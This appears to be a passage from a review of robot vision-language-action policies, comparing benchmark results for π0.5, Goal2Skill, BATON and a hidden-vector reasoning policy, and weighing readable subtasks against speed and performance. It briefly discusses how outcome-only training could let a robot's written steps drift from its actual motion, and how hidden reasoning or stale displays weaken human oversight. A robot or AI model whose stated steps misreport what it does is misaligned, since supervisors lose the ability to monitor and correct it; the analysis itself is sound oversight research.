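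Rewarding only outcomes also threatens learned steps, though it threatens their faithfulness more than the robot's performance. Suppose a robot writes "close the microwave" while it puts the bread in. If the bread ends up hot and on the plate, the robot earns the same reward as one that wrote the right step. With this kind of training, the robot could keep writing steps that gradually become less connected to its motion.

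### π0.5 with its subtasks switched off

Black and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether written subtasks help. They had versions of π0.5 do four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, with ten trials per chore. The score was the share of available points the robot earned. In the drawer task, for example, it earned one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.

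The versions shared the same low-level process and differed in where the subtasks came from. From best to worst, the main results were:

- **Full π0.5**, which writes a subtask and then acts on it, came first. It even beat a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks.
- **Subtasks in training only** came second. This version had learned to predict subtasks, but at run time the whole instruction went straight to the low-level policy.
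- **No subtasks at all**, in training or at run time, was significantly worse.
- **GPT-4 as the planner**, choosing from a list of common subtasks, came last.

The top two versions had the same training data, so the comparison is fair in that respect, although the full version needs extra computing to write its subtasks. It may still overstate the benefit of writing subtasks, because the low-level policy had learned to act on subtask phrases and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" may have been harder for it to follow.

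The version without any subtasks never saw the human labels, so its poor result shows their value. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from training on them. A company could pay for the labels, train on them, and then switch off the written subtasks to save time. It would keep much of the improvement, but supervisors would no longer see the subtasks. Models that act before explaining present a similar trade-off.

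A planner trained on robot data beat GPT-4, a general model given instructions, which partly supports Vedder. But some of that data came from people giving the robot verbal instructions one step at a time. These examples made up only about 11% of the high-level data for mobile robots, but leaving them out made the robot perform significantly worse.

Written subtasks also introduced a new kind of failure. The high-level policy sometimes strayed from the task and had the robot open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

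### Tasks that need a memory

Explicit steps should help more when the robot has to remember something it can no longer see. *Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a VLM that lists subtasks, records what has happened, checks progress and revises the plan after a failure. A fine-tuned π0.5 carries out each subtask.

The simulated benchmark RoboMME has 16 tasks, with 50 test episodes each. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each of its four task groups. FrameSamp is a VLA that also receives a selection of earlier camera images. The last row shows results for a related system that gets correct subgoals from the simulator.

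| Method | Counting | Hidden objects | Recalling a target | Copying a movement | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| FrameSamp | 66.0 | 26.0 | 34.5 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Goal2Skill | 52.0 | 57.0 | 69.5 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| Correct subgoals supplied | 83.5 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 66.0 | 82.8 |

The strongest competitor overall, MemER, which looks up important earlier images, reached 43.6%. Goal2Skill's headline figure of 70% covers only six of the tasks.

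Goal2Skill did best when what the robot had to remember was easy to put into words, such as which container hid the red cube. Earlier images helped more when the robot had to copy a movement. In one such task, the robot had to steer a stick along a route it had been shown. FrameSamp succeeded in 66% of episodes and Goal2Skill in 8%. The system with correct subgoals succeeded in 64%, so working out the right subgoals seems harder than acting on them.

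On five tasks from a second benchmark, RMBench, Goal2Skill averaged 32.4% success and π0.5 averaged 8.8%. Removing Goal2Skill's memory cut its average success on three of these tasks from 35.3% to 6.7%. π0.5 achieved 9.3% on the same three without any planner, so a readable plan can be worse than none. Liu and colleagues suggest that a planner with no record of finished steps repeats them or moves on too soon, so its instructions conflict with the scene.

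In these comparisons, Goal2Skill and π0.5 learned from the same number of demonstrations but were not otherwise matched. Goal2Skill's demonstrations were also divided into subtasks, and it could call an online VLM throughout the task, hide distracting objects from the low-level policy, and attempt each subtask up to three times. Removing its ability to diagnose failures and revise the plan lowered its success rate on two RMBench tasks from 28.0% to 17.5%. Some of its lead over π0.5 therefore comes from retries and extra computation, which an end-to-end policy might also use.

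### Practising one step at a time

Named steps can also reduce the number of attempts a robot needs to learn a long task. Suppose the task has K stages and the robot succeeds at each stage in one of every T attempts. It will need about T^K attempts to get through all the stages in one run, but only about K × T if it can practise each stage separately. With T = 3 and K = 5, practising the stages separately reduces the number of attempts from about 243 to about 15.

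In *Don't Drop the BATON*, Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026) built a system on this idea. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, moves the arm through free space with ordinary programs and calls a VLA for the parts that involve contact. The language model practises subtasks one at a time and then joins them. It writes conditions for each join in plain language, for example that the gripper must be inside the rim of the basket before the VLA takes over. It may choose a different grasp if the next subtask needs one.

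The benchmark, RoboMemArena, has 26 simulated household tasks of three to nine stages. BATON completed 63.5% of test episodes, compared with 46.1% for the best earlier method and 21.5% for π0.5. The 37.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the best earlier method and equals about 17 percentage points.

BATON and these two earlier policies had unequal resources. The earlier policies were trained on data from the benchmark, unlike BATON's VLA, but BATON had a much larger language model and 20 practice episodes on every task, though with the objects in different places from the test.

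A fairer comparison is with Harness VLA, which had the same language model, VLA, starting skills and number of practice episodes as BATON, but practised each task as a whole. Its success rate was 23.1%. Both systems plan in language, so the 40-point difference comes from practising the steps separately and checking the transitions between them, not from having readable steps. When Xu and colleagues removed one of BATON's three kinds of condition at a time, its success rate fell to about 38% on average.

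On a real arm, BATON moved two objects to a plate in 19 of 40 trials, Harness VLA in 11 and π0.5 in 3. π0.5 tended to follow a fixed path regardless of the state the previous step had left.

Practicing each stage separately is also relevant to Vedder's forecast. If training rewards only the finished task, a robot that seldom finishes will seldom learn from the reward. Dividing the task into stages gives it more frequent feedback. This matters less when a simulator can run millions of attempts or the policy already performs each stage well. Separate practice requires only a division into stages, which an engineer could use in training without showing it to a supervisor.

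### Reasoning without words

A policy might keep the benefit of an intermediate step without putting that step into words. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that text is too coarse for controlling motion. A phrase such as "put the bread in" stays the same for many action chunks and gives little information about the movement needed at a given moment.

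Their policy, built on π0.5, reasons in lists of numbers:

1. From the images and the instruction, the network generates up to two lists, called continuous thoughts.
2. An encoder compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers. Training pushes the codes towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so that they share a common format.
3. A decoder expands the codes again, and the policy uses them, along with the images and the instruction, to generate the next 16 commands.
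4. During training, a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first's, decodes the same codes and has to predict the correct commands too.

Training minimises

L = L_action + L_code + 0.1 × L_verify

where L_action is the policy's own error in predicting motion, L_code keeps the codes accurate and in the common format, and L_verify is the second copy's error. Wu and colleagues call the thoughts "verifiable" because of this last term. The verifier is another network, so the word promises nothing to a human reader.

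On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar tasks, average success rose from 58.0% for π0.5 to 64.0% for the policy with thoughts. A version without the thoughts reached 60.6%, so the thoughts and their special training account for a little over half of the gain. The improvement was largest where the robot had to act differently. When objects had moved, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%.

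On two real robots, the share of subtasks completed also rose, from 49% to 69% on one and from 59% to 75% on the other. The first robot, which has two arms, finished the whole task in 18 of 40 trials, compared with 7 when it ran π0.5. These main comparisons show that hidden reasoning can help, but they include no policy that reasons in text, so they don't show which kind of reasoning works better.

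An overseer sees only numbers, which Wu and colleagues compress into a plot. The plot was informative in one test. While the robot was reaching for green socks on its left, someone threw them to its right, and the line on the plot moved from the pattern for socks on the left to the one for socks on the right. An engineer with reference runs for both cases could interpret that change, but a supervisor who saw the line move during an unfamiliar task could not tell whether the robot had changed its target or its grip, and would have no text to correct.

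Hidden thoughts may nevertheless influence the motion more reliably than written ones, because training continually tests whether they help predict it. The policy still receives the images directly, so the thoughts need not control everything. The argument for readable steps has two premises: that a person can understand the step, and that the step governs the motion. This design gives up the first for a better chance of satisfying the second.

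### Fifty commands a second

π0.5 sends 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. Generating a one-second chunk of commands takes ten passes through its small action expert, but each token of text takes another pass through the much larger VLM.

Suppose a policy takes half a second to write a subtask, and each action chunk moves the robot for half a second. If the policy wrote a new subtask before every chunk and the robot waited for the text, the arm would stand still at least half the time. Longer text causes longer pauses, as in the original ECoT policy, which took five seconds per action.

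The usual solution is to run the levels at different rates. π0.5 writes subtasks less often than it generates motion. Goal2Skill generates motion continually, checks progress after a set number of chunks, and plans only at the start or when something has gone wrong.

The slower level then works from older images. If a system starts writing a subtask every R seconds and takes G seconds to write it, the image behind the displayed words is G seconds old when they appear and R + G seconds old when the next words replace them. Its average age is

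G + R/2

The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* chose a new command every four seconds. With R = 4 and G = 0.5, the displayed step would be based on an image 2.5 seconds old on average and 4.5 seconds old at worst. In the worst case, a low-level policy that replans every half second would have responded to eight newer images. If the bread fell out of the gripper, the arm might already be reaching for it while the screen still showed "put the bread in".

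A display like this can be out of date and still faithful, because the low-level policy may still be using the old phrase. It is more misleading when parts of the system use different versions of the instruction, as happens when π0.7 acts on new words and an old subgoal picture. A system's record of its progress can also be wrong. In one Goal2Skill task, the robot had to swing a cube back and forth three times and then press a button. The system at first counted the steps in its plan, but that count stopped matching the number of swings the arm had made. A check that counted the cube's arrivals on each side fixed the problem.

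Displaying the image's timestamp next to the subtask would at least let a supervisor see how old the image is. Refreshing the text 50 times a second would be pointless, because nobody can read that fast. A supervisor mainly needs to see a new step before the robot begins it. If the robot displayed each new step and waited one second, the seven steps of the bread task would take seven seconds longer, which is a small delay for heating bread but a large one on a packing line.

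Continuous thoughts largely avoid this problem. On the two-armed robot, the policy ran ten times a second, with new thoughts each time.

### Where the comparisons are fair

The clearest measured losses in speed and performance come from particular designs. Writing out long reasoning before every action slows a robot badly. A robot whose planner has no memory can do worse than one with no planner, and a verbal plan did worse than stored images when the robot had to copy a movement. Requiring a model to base every decision on a fixed list of concepts lowered accuracy in the bird-identification test, though not on the x-rays.

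The best evidence of a benefit is for short, learned subtasks. With the same training data, π0.5 did better when it wrote subtasks at run time, and training on subtask labels helped even when it wrote none. BATON's advantage over Harness VLA also comes from a well-controlled comparison, but it supports practicing subtasks separately and checking the transitions between them, rather than using readable words.

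Most of the larger claims rest on unequal comparisons. Goal2Skill and BATON both had extra attempts and could call a large model, while the end-to-end policies they beat had neither advantage. A fair test would give an end-to-end policy the same demonstrations, subtask labels, practice episodes and computing time, and let it retry as often. It would also include a version that reasons in hidden vectors, since a manufacturer concerned only with performance might choose it.
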